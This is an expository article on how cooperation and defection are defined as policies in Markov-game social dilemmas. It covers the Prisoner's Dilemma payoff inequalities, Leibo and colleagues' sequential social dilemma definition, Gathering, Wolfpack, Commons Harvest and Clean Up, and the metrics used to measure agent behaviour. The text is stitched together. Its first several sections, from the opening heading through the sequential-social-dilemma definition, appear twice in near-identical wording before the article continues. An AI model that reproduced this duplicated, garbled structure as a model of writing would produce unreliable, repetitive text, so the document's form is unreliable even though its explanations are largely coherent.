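# Defining cooperative and defecting policies in Markov-game social dilemmas

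## Why cooperation belongs to policies and not to single moves

In a social dilemma, each participant has a reason to act selfishly, although all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated. In a fishery, for example, each boat gains by catching more, but the whole fleet loses when the fish run out. Game theorists usually study social dilemmas with a matrix game, a table of what each player receives for every combination of moves. In the simplest matrix games, two players each choose between a move named "cooperate" and a move named "defect", so anyone who sees the moves can tell who cooperated.

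Many real dilemmas unfold over time, as do the simulated worlds in which computer scientists train artificial agents. An agent in such a world takes hundreds of small steps, none of which is labelled as cooperation or defection. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two fields on this point. Models in complex systems science typically include cooperation as a ready-made action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Cooperation is typically not one of their available actions, so they have to learn what a cooperative strategy is and how to carry it out. A researcher who wants to call such an agent a cooperator or a defector must therefore apply the label to a whole pattern of behaviour and be able to justify that choice.

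### The matrix game and its four payoffs

The best-known matrix game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells who may each confess or stay silent. Each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent is therefore the cooperative move, and confessing is the defecting move.

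Four letters describe any symmetric game of this shape. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the DeepMind paper that carried social dilemmas over from matrix games to games played in time, call a matrix game a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four inequalities, which they take from Macy and Flache (2002):

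1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The first three make mutual cooperation worth having, and the fourth gives a player some reason to defect. That reason differs across the three classic games below, which are shown with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use.

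| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |

In Chicken, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator (4 rather than 3) but by cooperating against a defector (1 rather than 0). In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is the suspicion that the other player will. The Prisoner's Dilemma combines both motives, so a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

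### Taking turns at defecting

The third inequality bears directly on whether the moves are named accurately. Suppose R = 3, T = 7, P = 1 and S = 0. These payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, which is enough to make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 each per round, but two who take turns defecting each earn 7 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 3.5.

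The turn-takers average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each that a pair earns by always cooperating, even though each turn-taker defects in half of all rounds. Counting cooperative moves would therefore rank them well below the pair that always cooperates. It would also rank them level with two players who toss a coin each round, although the coin-tossers land in the four cells of the table equally often and average only 2.75.

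With these numbers 2R is 6 and T + S is 7, so the third inequality fails. *Fairness over Equality*, a 2026 paper on unequal players, describes the condition as each agent preferring mutual cooperation to alternating between cooperation and defection. Some definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma include a weaker version, R ≥ ½(T + S), and others omit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when R < ½(T + S), universal cooperation need not be Pareto optimal, meaning that another arrangement may make some player better off and nobody worse off. The players don't need to coordinate to do better. In the example above, if each independently cooperates with probability 5/6, each expects about 3.08 a round, compared with 3 from constant cooperation.

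Learners can fail to find alternation. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, where alternation pays each player 4 a round. Each player repeatedly tried small changes to its strategy, and a "selfish" learner kept a change only if its own payoff rose. Two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all. When one of the two instead weighed the joint payoff and the gap between the players' payoffs, the pair found alternation in the great majority of runs. A second game in the study has R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0, so "cooperate" is the better move whatever the partner does. Over 99% of runs with two selfish learners ended at 1 each, the payoff from constant cooperation. With one learner of the other kind, over 99% ended at 1.25 each,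 the payoff from taking turns, even though these pairs made fewer cooperative moves.

The third inequality excludes the games discussed above, and in a game that meets all four conditions, no mixture of moves gives a higher total payoff than constant mutual cooperation. Even in such a game, single moves are hard to interpret. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, while an unconditional defector always defects. After the partner defects, both players defect. If the partner had cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated and the unconditional defector would still have defected, because they follow different rules.

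### Markov games, policies and long-run value

Markov games allow for such rules and for a world that changes as the players act. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step all the agents act at once. The current state and their joint action determine each agent's reward and, possibly with some randomness, the next state. Earlier history has no further influence, which is what "Markov" refers to.

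Leibo and colleagues work with two players who each see only part of the state. Player i receives an observation, and its policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action for every observation the player might receive. A policy is thus complete in a way that a record of play is not: it covers situations that never came up. The long-run value of a pair of policies to player i, starting from state $s_0$, is

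$$V_i^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward to player i at step t, $a_t$ is the joint action, and the expectation averages over chance in the policies and in the world. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

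Both policies appear in the formula, so a policy has a value only against a given partner. The formula also takes both policies as fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their policies stay fixed, but incorrect for a training run in which all the agents change at once. Values of this kind therefore describe how finished policies perform against each other, not the process that produced them.

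A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) derives its matrix games from a Markov game by requiring that actions do not affect how the state changes and that rewards do not depend on the state. Under those conditions, a move has the same immediate consequences every time anyone makes it and no physical consequences afterwards, so the move itself can be called cooperative or defecting, at least within a single round. Even turn-taking requires more than a single state, because a policy that reacts only to the present observation can take turns only if the observation shows whose turn it is.

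### A step forward and a shot of the beam

Leibo and colleagues built two Markov games in which both conditions fail. In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of frames. Each agent has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, rotating left or right, standing still, and firing a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is temporarily removed from the game. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to collect apples without competition.

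A step forward in Gathering may take an agent onto an apple, or it may bring a rival into its line of fire. Beam use serves as a measure of aggression in this game, but a single shot is still ambiguous. A shot at empty ground does nothing, and it takes two hits to remove a rival. The benefit of removing a rival depends on how fast the apples grow back. Leibo and colleagues observe that when apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, there is no motive to shoot, and their agents did not learn to.

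The other game, Wolfpack, has two wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. The last step onto the prey is the same action in both cases, and the other wolf's position determines whether the capture is joint or solitary.

A second difficulty is that immediate reward does not reliably identify the defecting action. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes these games as ones in which selfish actions bring immediate benefits while their effects on the group develop over a longer period. That fits overfishing well, but not Gathering, where tagging another agent earns nothing in itself and the defector gains only later, by collecting apples without interference. Leibo and colleagues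 found that agents that discounted the future less tagged more readily, and they think this delay is the likely reason. A rule that labels the immediately rewarding action as defection would find the greedy catch in a fishery, but in Gathering it would find the harmless act of picking an apple.

Different sequences of actions can also be forms of the same cooperative behavior. Two ways of cooperating emerged in Wolfpack. In one, the wolves first found each other and then hunted the prey together. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived. A list of cooperative actions based only on the first strategy would leave out waiting beside the prey. Leibo and colleagues also describe a narrow corridor, where cooperation may mean standing aside to let a partner through and defection may mean blocking a rival's way. The cooperator and the defector may both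 stand still at the crucial moment and differ only in which square they occupy.

### The definition of a sequential social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues respond by moving the names from actions to policies and keeping the four inequalities. Take a policy $\pi^C$ that counts as cooperative and a policy $\pi^D$ that counts as defecting. Let each player adopt one or the other for the whole game, and compute the long-run values from a starting state s. Writing player 1's policy first, the four payoffs are

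$$R(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s), \quad P(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s), \quad S(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s), \quad T(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s).$$

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. It has the same shape as the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each "move" is a complete policy and each entry is a long-run return. The matrix is called "empirical" because researchers usually fill it in by playing the policies against each other many times and averaging the returns.

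A sequential social dilemma is then a triple $(\mathcal{M}, \Pi^C, \Pi^D)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a Markov game and $\Pi^C$ and $\Pi^D$ are disjoint sets of policies "said to implement cooperation and defection respectively". The game qualifies when it has states from which policies in the two sets produce payoffs that satisfy the four inequalities.

The sets $\Pi^C$ and $\Pi^D$ are part of the dilemma, so a Markov game cannot be classified as a social dilemma or not until someone has chosen them, and a different choice may change the answer. Leibo and colleagues add that a policy counts as cooperative or defecting by properties of the play it generates, but their formal definition does not specify those properties. It also does not specify whether every pair of policies drawn from the two sets must satisfy the inequalities or whether one pair is enough. I think this last gap is more a practical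 choice than an oversight, since they estimate the payoffs by averaging over many sampled pairs.

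## Why cooperation belongs to policies and not to single moves

In a social dilemma, each participant has a reason to act selfishly, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Fisheries are a standard example because each boat gains by catching more, but the whole fleet loses when the fish run out. Game theorists usually study such situations with a matrix game, a table of what each player receives for every combination of moves. In the simplest matrix games, two players each choose between moves named "cooperate" and "defect", so anyone who sees the moves can tell who cooperated.

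Many real dilemmas unfold over time, as do the simulated worlds in which computer scientists train artificial agents. An agent in such a world takes hundreds of small steps, none of which is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) describe this as a difference between two fields. Models in complex systems science typically include cooperation as a ready-made action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, cooperation is typically not an available action, so the agents have to learn what a cooperative strategy is and how to carry it out. A researcher who wants to call such an agent a cooperator or a defector must therefore apply the label to a whole pattern of behaviour and justify that choice.

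### The matrix game and its four payoffs

The best-known matrix game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which two prisoners sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which is the cooperative move, or confess, which is the defecting move. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

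Four letters describe any symmetric game of this shape. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, carried social dilemmas over from matrix games to games that play out in time. They call a matrix game a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four inequalities, in a formulation that they take from Macy and Flache (2002):

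1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even mixture of the sucker and temptation payoffs.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation worthwhile, and the fourth gives a player some reason to defect. That reason differs across the three classic games below, which are shown with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use.

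| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (4 instead of 3) but does better by cooperating against a defector (1 instead of 0). In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is the suspicion that the other player will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has both motives, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

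### Taking turns at defecting

The third inequality affects how far one can trust the names of moves. Suppose R = 3, T = 7, P = 1 and S = 0. The order T > R > P > S holds, which satisfies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's basic definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If two players cooperate in every round, each earns 3 a round. If they take turns defecting, each earns 7 in one round and 0 in the next, which averages 3.5 a round.

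The turn-takers both do better than the pair that always cooperates, even though each of them defects in half of all rounds. Counting cooperative moves would rank them well below that pair. It would also rank them level with two players who each toss a coin every round, although the coin-tossers reach all four cells of the table equally often and average only 2.75.

With these numbers 2R is 6 and T + S is 7, so the third inequality fails. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a paper on dilemmas between unequal players, describes that inequality as a preference for mutual cooperation over alternating between the two moves. Some definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma include a slightly weaker version, R ≥ ½(T + S). Where this version fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, universal cooperation need not be Pareto optimal, meaning that some other arrangement can make a player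 better off and nobody worse off. In the example above, the players can do better even without coordinating. If each independently cooperates with probability 5/6, each expects about 3.08 a round, compared with 3 from constant cooperation.

Learners can fail to find alternation even when it would earn them more. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, where alternation gives each player an average of 4 a round. Each simulated player repeatedly tried a small change to its strategy. A "selfish" learner kept the change only if its own payoff rose, and two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate. When one of the two instead weighed the joint payoff and the gap between the players' payoffs, the pair overwhelmingly found alternation. A second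 game has R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0, so the move called "cooperate" is better whatever the partner does. Over 99% of runs with two selfish learners ended at 1 each, the payoff from constant cooperation. With one learner of the other kind, over 99% ended at 1.25 each, the payoff from taking turns, so these pairs earned more than the selfish pairs while making fewer cooperative moves.

The argument so far concerns games that the third inequality excludes. In a game that meets all four conditions, no mixture of moves beats constant mutual cooperation in total payoff. Even then, it is hard to tell from a single move whether a player is cooperative. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's last move, while an unconditional defector always defects. In the round after a partner defects, both defect. They differ in what they would have done if the partner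 had cooperated, which depends on the rule each player follows.

### Markov games, policies and long-run value

Markov games allow for such rules and for a world that changes as the players act. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by its agents, its states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once. The current state and their joint action determine each agent's reward and the next state, though chance may also affect which state comes next. Earlier history has no further influence on either, which is what "Markov" refers to.

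Leibo and colleagues work with two players who each see only part of the state. Player i receives an observation, and its policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action for every observation the player might receive. A policy is thus complete in a way that a record of play is not: it covers situations that never came up. The long-run value of a pair of policies to player i, starting from state $s_0$, is

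$$V_i^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward to player i at step t, $a_t$ is the joint action, and the expectation averages over chance in the policies and in the world. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, the default in their experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

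Both policies appear in the formula, so a policy's value depends on its partner's policy. The formula also takes both policies as fixed, so the values don't describe the process that produced them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the related point that it is correct to treat the other agents as part of the environment while their policies stay fixed, but not during a training run in which all the agents are changing at once.

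A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) reduces Markov games to matrix games by requiring that actions do not affect how the state changes and that rewards do not depend on the state. A given pair of moves then always has the same payoffs and no effect on the state, so a single move can be called cooperation or defection, at least within one round. Even turn-taking requires more than a single state, because a policy that reacts only to the present observation can take turns only if the observation shows whose turn it is.

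### A step forward and a shot of the beam

Leibo and colleagues built two Markov games in which both conditions fail. In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of frames. Each agent has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, standing still, and firing a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself.

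A step forward in Gathering may take an agent onto an apple or bring a rival within range of its beam. Beam use serves as a measure of aggression in this game, but a single shot is still ambiguous. A shot at empty ground does nothing, and it takes two hits to remove a rival. How much the shooter gains from that removal depends on how fast apples grow back. When they grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents had nothing to gain from shooting and did not learn to do it.

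In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger when both wolves are present. The last step onto the prey is the same action in a joint hunt as in a solitary one, and the other wolf's position determines which kind of hunt it completes.

An immediate reward does not reliably identify the defecting action. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) characterises these games as ones in which selfish actions bring immediate rewards while their effects on the group take longer to develop. That fits overfishing well but Gathering badly, because a defector in Gathering also has to wait. The shot itself earns nothing, and the gain comes later, as apples collected without interference. Leibo and colleagues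 found that agents that discounted the future less took to shooting more readily, and they think this delay is the likely reason. Looking for the action with an immediate reward would identify the greedy catch in a fishery, but in Gathering it would identify the harmless act of picking an apple.

Different sequences of actions can also amount to the same conduct. Two ways of cooperating emerged in Wolfpack. In one, the wolves first found each other and then went after the prey together. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before making the capture. A list of cooperative actions based only on the first pair would omit waiting. Leibo and colleagues also mention a narrow corridor, where cooperation may mean standing aside for a partner and defection may mean blocking a rival. In both cases the player may be standing still at the crucial moment, and only its position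 differs.

### The definition of a sequential social dilemma

Their solution is to move the names from actions to policies and keep the four inequalities. Take a policy $\pi^C$ that counts as cooperative and a policy $\pi^D$ that counts as defecting. Let each player adopt one or the other for the whole game, and compute the long-run values from a starting state s. With player 1's policy written first, the four payoffs are

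$$R(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s), \quad P(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s), \quad S(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s), \quad T(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s).$$

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. It has the same shape as the Prisoner's Dilemma table, but each "move" is a complete policy and each entry is a long-run return. The researcher estimates the entries by playing the policies against each other many times and averaging the returns. The definition assumes that player 2 would get the same four numbers with the roles reversed. That assumption fails when the players differ in position or ability, so *Fairness over Equality* states the inequalities for each player separately.

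A sequential social dilemma is then a triple $(\mathcal{M}, \Pi^C, \Pi^D)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a Markov game and $\Pi^C$ and $\Pi^D$ are disjoint sets of policies "said to implement cooperation and defection respectively". The Markov game qualifies when the payoffs from some states satisfy the four inequalities.

The sets $\Pi^C$ and $\Pi^D$ are part of the dilemma's definition, because the inequalities cannot be evaluated until someone has chosen them. A different choice may change whether the same Markov game counts as a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues add that a policy counts as cooperative or defecting by properties of the play it generates, but the formal definition does not specify which properties. It also does not specify whether every pair of policies from the two sets must satisfy the inequalities or whether one pair is enough.

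A policy can be neither cooperative nor defecting, whereas every move in a matrix game is one or the other. Leibo and colleagues remark that cooperativeness in sequential behaviour is usually a matter of degree; for example, one agent may fire its beam constantly, another occasionally, and a third never. They therefore place policies on a continuous scale and use thresholds to define the two categories, which can leave some policies in the middle that belong to neither.

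The empirical matrix also loses information, because many different Markov games can reduce to the same four numbers. Gathering and Wolfpack both yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. They argue that defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, where it requires aiming at a moving rival instead of just picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, where it requires hunting together. The matrix omits this difficulty because a player in a matrix game defects simply by choosing to, whereas an agent in a Markov game must also learn how.

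### Two harvesters

A game small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to check definitions like these with numbers. The two-harvester example is an invention for that purpose and comes from no published study. Two players share a renewable stock, such as fish in a lake. Its size x runs from 0 (nothing left) to 1 (as much as the lake can hold). At each step player i takes a fraction $h_i$ of the stock, and the stock changes by

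$$x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)\bigl(1 - x(t)\bigr) - (h_1 + h_2)\,x(t).$$

The middle term is natural growth, which is slow when the lake has few fish or is nearly full, and fastest when the stock is at half the lake's capacity. Player i's reward is its catch, $h_i x(t)$. This is a Markov game with the stock as its state and the harvesting rates as its actions, and both players see the whole state.

Suppose both players keep their rates constant. The stock stops changing when growth equals the harvest, that is, when $x(1 - x) = (h_1 + h_2)x$. Apart from an empty lake, the only solution is

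$$x^* = 1 - h_1 - h_2,$$

so in the long run player i earns on average

$$h_i\,(1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

per step. Both formulas hold when the rates sum to at most 1. Above that, the harvest exceeds growth at every stock size and the lake empties.

The stock converges to this level. With $H = h_1 + h_2$ and $d = x - x^*$, the rule for the stock becomes $d(t+1) = d(t)\,(H - d(t))$. If H is below 1 and the starting stock is above 0, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the distance d shrinks towards zero. If the lake starts full, d equals H, so the factor is zero and the stock settles after one step. The discounted value from a full lake is therefore $h_i + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,h_i(1 - H)$. Multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, this value approaches the average payoff as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

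With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the stock settles at 0.5 and the players earn 0.10 and 0.15 a step. If the second player raises its rate to 0.4, the stock settles at 0.4 and the payoffs become 0.08 and 0.16, so the second player gains 0.01 a step and the first loses 0.02. Starting from a full lake, the first player earns 0.2 in the first step whichever of the two rates the second player uses, and its loss begins only once the stock has fallen.

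An observer can't infer a player's harvest rate from the size of a single catch alone. A catch of 0.1 may be a tenth of a full lake or a fifth of a half-full one. To tell these apart, the observer needs to know the state or, better, the policy.

This example compares only policies that harvest at a constant rate $h_i$. The rules of the game would also allow a player to harvest less when the stock runs low, or to harvest more after the other player has harvested more. Leaving such policies out gives every pair of policies an exact payoff, and it also means that no player in the example can retaliate.

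## Choosing a measure of behaviour: beam use, joint capture, harvesting and cleaning

In the two-harvester example, a policy is just a harvesting rate, so anyone can rank policies from restrained to greedy. In Gathering or Wolfpack, a policy is a neural network that takes in an image of the agent's surroundings and selects an action, and nobody can tell how aggressive it is by inspecting its weights. Leibo and colleagues therefore let the policies play and rank them by a behaviour metric, a number computed from how the agents behave.

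There is usually more than one reasonable way to turn an agent's steps into such a number, and the choice can change how agents rank.

### Gathering: shots per step of shared play

Leibo and colleagues measure aggression in Gathering by dividing the number of times an agent fires its beam by the number of steps during which both agents are in play. Without this division, an agent whose rival was absent for most of an episode might appear peaceful only because it usually had no target.

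Dividing by the steps of shared play can make an agent with better aim appear more aggressive, even if it fires no more often. Suppose an agent fires 60 shots in an episode of 1,000 steps. If both agents stay in play throughout, its beam-use rate is 60/1,000 = 0.06. If instead twelve of the shots hit, and every second hit removes the rival for 100 steps, the six removals leave only 400 steps of shared play. The same 60 shots then give a rate of 60/400 = 0.15, which is two and a half times as high.

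Whether 0.15 is misleading depends on when the agent fired. If all 60 shots fell within the 400 shared steps, the agent did fire at that rate while it had a target. If it fired evenly throughout the episode, only 24 fell within those steps, and 24/400 is again 0.06. Leibo and colleagues describe the numerator as the number of beam actions during a time horizon, which would include shots fired while the rival was away. Counting only the shots fired during shared play would remove the distortion.

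This could affect their results, because the length of a removal is one of the two settings they varied. They found more aggressive policies where removals lasted longer, but part of that difference may arise because longer removals also shrink the denominator. The other setting was how long apples took to regrow, and agents also used the beam more when apples were scarcer. That finding is harder to attribute to the denominator, since slower regrowth shrinks it only if agents are already tagging each other.

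Random exploration also makes agents fire the beam. During training, the agents chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1. One of the eight actions is the beam, so even at the end, an agent that had learned never to fire would still fire at a rate of 0.1/8 = 0.0125, or about 12 times in 1,000 steps. A researcher who measures beam use should first switch exploration off, or treat rates near that level as zero.

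Even an accurate count of beam use doesn't distinguish an unprovoked attack from a shot fired as punishment, or a hit from a miss. An agent that stands still for the whole episode scores zero, as does one that picks apples without firing.

### Wolfpack: how many wolves share a capture

A capture in Wolfpack is joint if both wolves are inside a diamond-shaped region around the prey when one of them touches it. A joint capture earns more because, in the game's story, two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one. Leibo and colleagues measure defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture. With two wolves, this equals the share of captures that were solitary. If three captures out of ten are solitary, the average is 17/10 = 1.7 and the metric is 0.3.

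The denominator is the number of captures, so a pair that catches the prey twice can get the same score as a pair that catches it forty times, and a pair that never catches it gets no score. The metric also describes the pair rather than either wolf. Suppose one wolf always runs straight at the prey and ignores its partner, while the partner stays close behind. Every capture is joint and both wolves score 0, although only the follower acted to make the captures joint. To rank individual policies, a researcher could instead count how often a wolf within reach of the prey waits for its partner to arrive. This would detect the waiting strategy described earlier, but not the one in which the wolves find each other first.

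The size of the capture region also affects the metric. Leibo and colleagues found more wolves per capture when the capture radius was larger, and they interpret this as a higher degree of cooperation. Some increase would occur even if the wolves ignored each other. Suppose the second wolf is equally likely to be anywhere on a grid of 400 squares at the moment of capture. Ignoring the edges, a diamond that reaches 2 squares from the prey covers 13 squares, so about 3% of captures would be joint. A diamond that reaches 6 squares covers 85, so about 21% would be joint. The metric would fall from 0.97 to 0.79 even though both wolves moved exactly as before. One remedy is to compare the real figure with a chance figure, obtained by pairing one wolf's path with the path of a wolf from a different episode.

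### Commons Harvest: harvesting rate and restraint

Apples in Commons Harvest, unlike those in Gathering, can stop growing back. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call the game Harvest and run it with five agents for 1,000 steps. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and apples grow back faster where more uncollected apples remain nearby. Once agents have picked every apple in an area, none grow there again. The group therefore does better if its members hold back, especially where several are picking in the same area.

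The obvious measure is the harvesting rate, the number of apples an agent picks per step, but it is not enough because of how apples regrow. According to the supplement to the 2018 paper, an empty place regrows its apple with a probability per step of 0.05 if at least three apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and 0 if none do. In an invented example, a patch has five places arranged in a plus sign, so each place lies within two squares of all the others, and there are no other apples nearby.

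| Apples left | Chance that a given empty place regrows | Expected regrowth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that picks one apple every 20 steps has a harvesting rate of 0.05 apples per step. While two to four apples are left, apples on average regrow at least as fast as the agent picks them. With one apple left, there is a 67% chance that nothing regrows in the next 20 steps, in which case the agent's next pick destroys the patch. The agent's harvesting rate is the same whether it does no lasting harm or destroys the patch.

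Measuring the share of the local stock that the agent takes would help, as the rate in the two-harvester example does. Picking one apple out of five takes a fifth of the stock, while picking the last apple takes all of it. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, go further and count only last apples. In their variant, HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when its last apple, which they call "endangered", is eaten. Their abstention score is 1 if an agent eats no endangered apples during an episode, and it falls as the agent eats more of them or eats them earlier. A score of 0 would require eating one from every patch on the first step, which is impossible.

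McKee and colleagues tested the score on agents trained to aim for different divisions of reward between themselves and others. The more the agents were trained to favour others, the more they abstained (p = 0.006). They also stayed farther from other agents, which helps because too many harvesters can quickly exhaust a patch.

The abstention score does not penalize an agent for reducing a patch to its last apple. An agent that picks four apples from a patch of five and then leaves gets a perfect score of 1, while a newcomer that picks the remaining apple loses points. An agent that never picks anything also scores 1. Distance is ambiguous too, because an agent may simply be staying out of range of other agents' beams.

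In *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of nine game environments with a metric for each, Guo, Shi and colleagues use the number of apples left on the map. They acknowledge that this number stays high when very altruistic agents pick nothing. Their results show a milder form of this problem in the open version of the game. Agents trained to care only about others' rewards left about 38 apples and earned a return of about 255, while agents trained on a shared reward left about 24 and earned about 420. One reason may be that unpicked apples can slow regrowth, as in the plus-shaped patch, where regrowth is fastest with three apples left and slower with four.

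### Clean Up: four ways to measure a contribution

Agents can sustain Commons Harvest through restraint alone, but in Clean Up some of them have to clean. Apples grow in an orchard, and waste that builds up in a separate river or aquifer slows their growth until, at a certain level, growth stops. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they must leave the orchard to do so, which means they cannot pick apples while they clean. In the 2018 version, each step adds waste with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river. The game starts at that saturation point, so no agent earns any reward until at least one of them cleans.

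A researcher could measure an agent's contribution by how many steps it spends in the river, how many cleaning actions it takes, how much pollution it removes, or the pollution level at which it starts cleaning. These measures can give conflicting results.

| Measure over one episode | Agent A | Agent B | Higher contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent in the river | 300 | 120 | A |
| Cleaning actions | 100 | 110 | B |
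| Cells of pollution removed | 90 | 70 | A |
| Average pollution level when cleaning starts | 35% | 15% | B |

Agent A waits until the river is full of waste, then spends a long time there, and its 100 cleaning actions remove 90 cells of waste. Agent B makes short, early trips and fires its cleaning beam at nearly every step, but there is less waste to hit, so its 110 actions remove 70 cells. Measured by waste removed, B looks like the weaker contributor, although it cleans while apples are still growing well and A lets growth almost stop before it starts cleaning.

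Time in the river is also a flawed measure because an agent can be there without cleaning, and a count of cleaning actions can include wasted ones. McKee and colleagues count the pollution that each agent removes, so a cleaning beam that clears two cells adds two to an agent's score, and one fired outside the river adds nothing. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, treat an agent's contribution as proportional to both its cleaning time and its skill.

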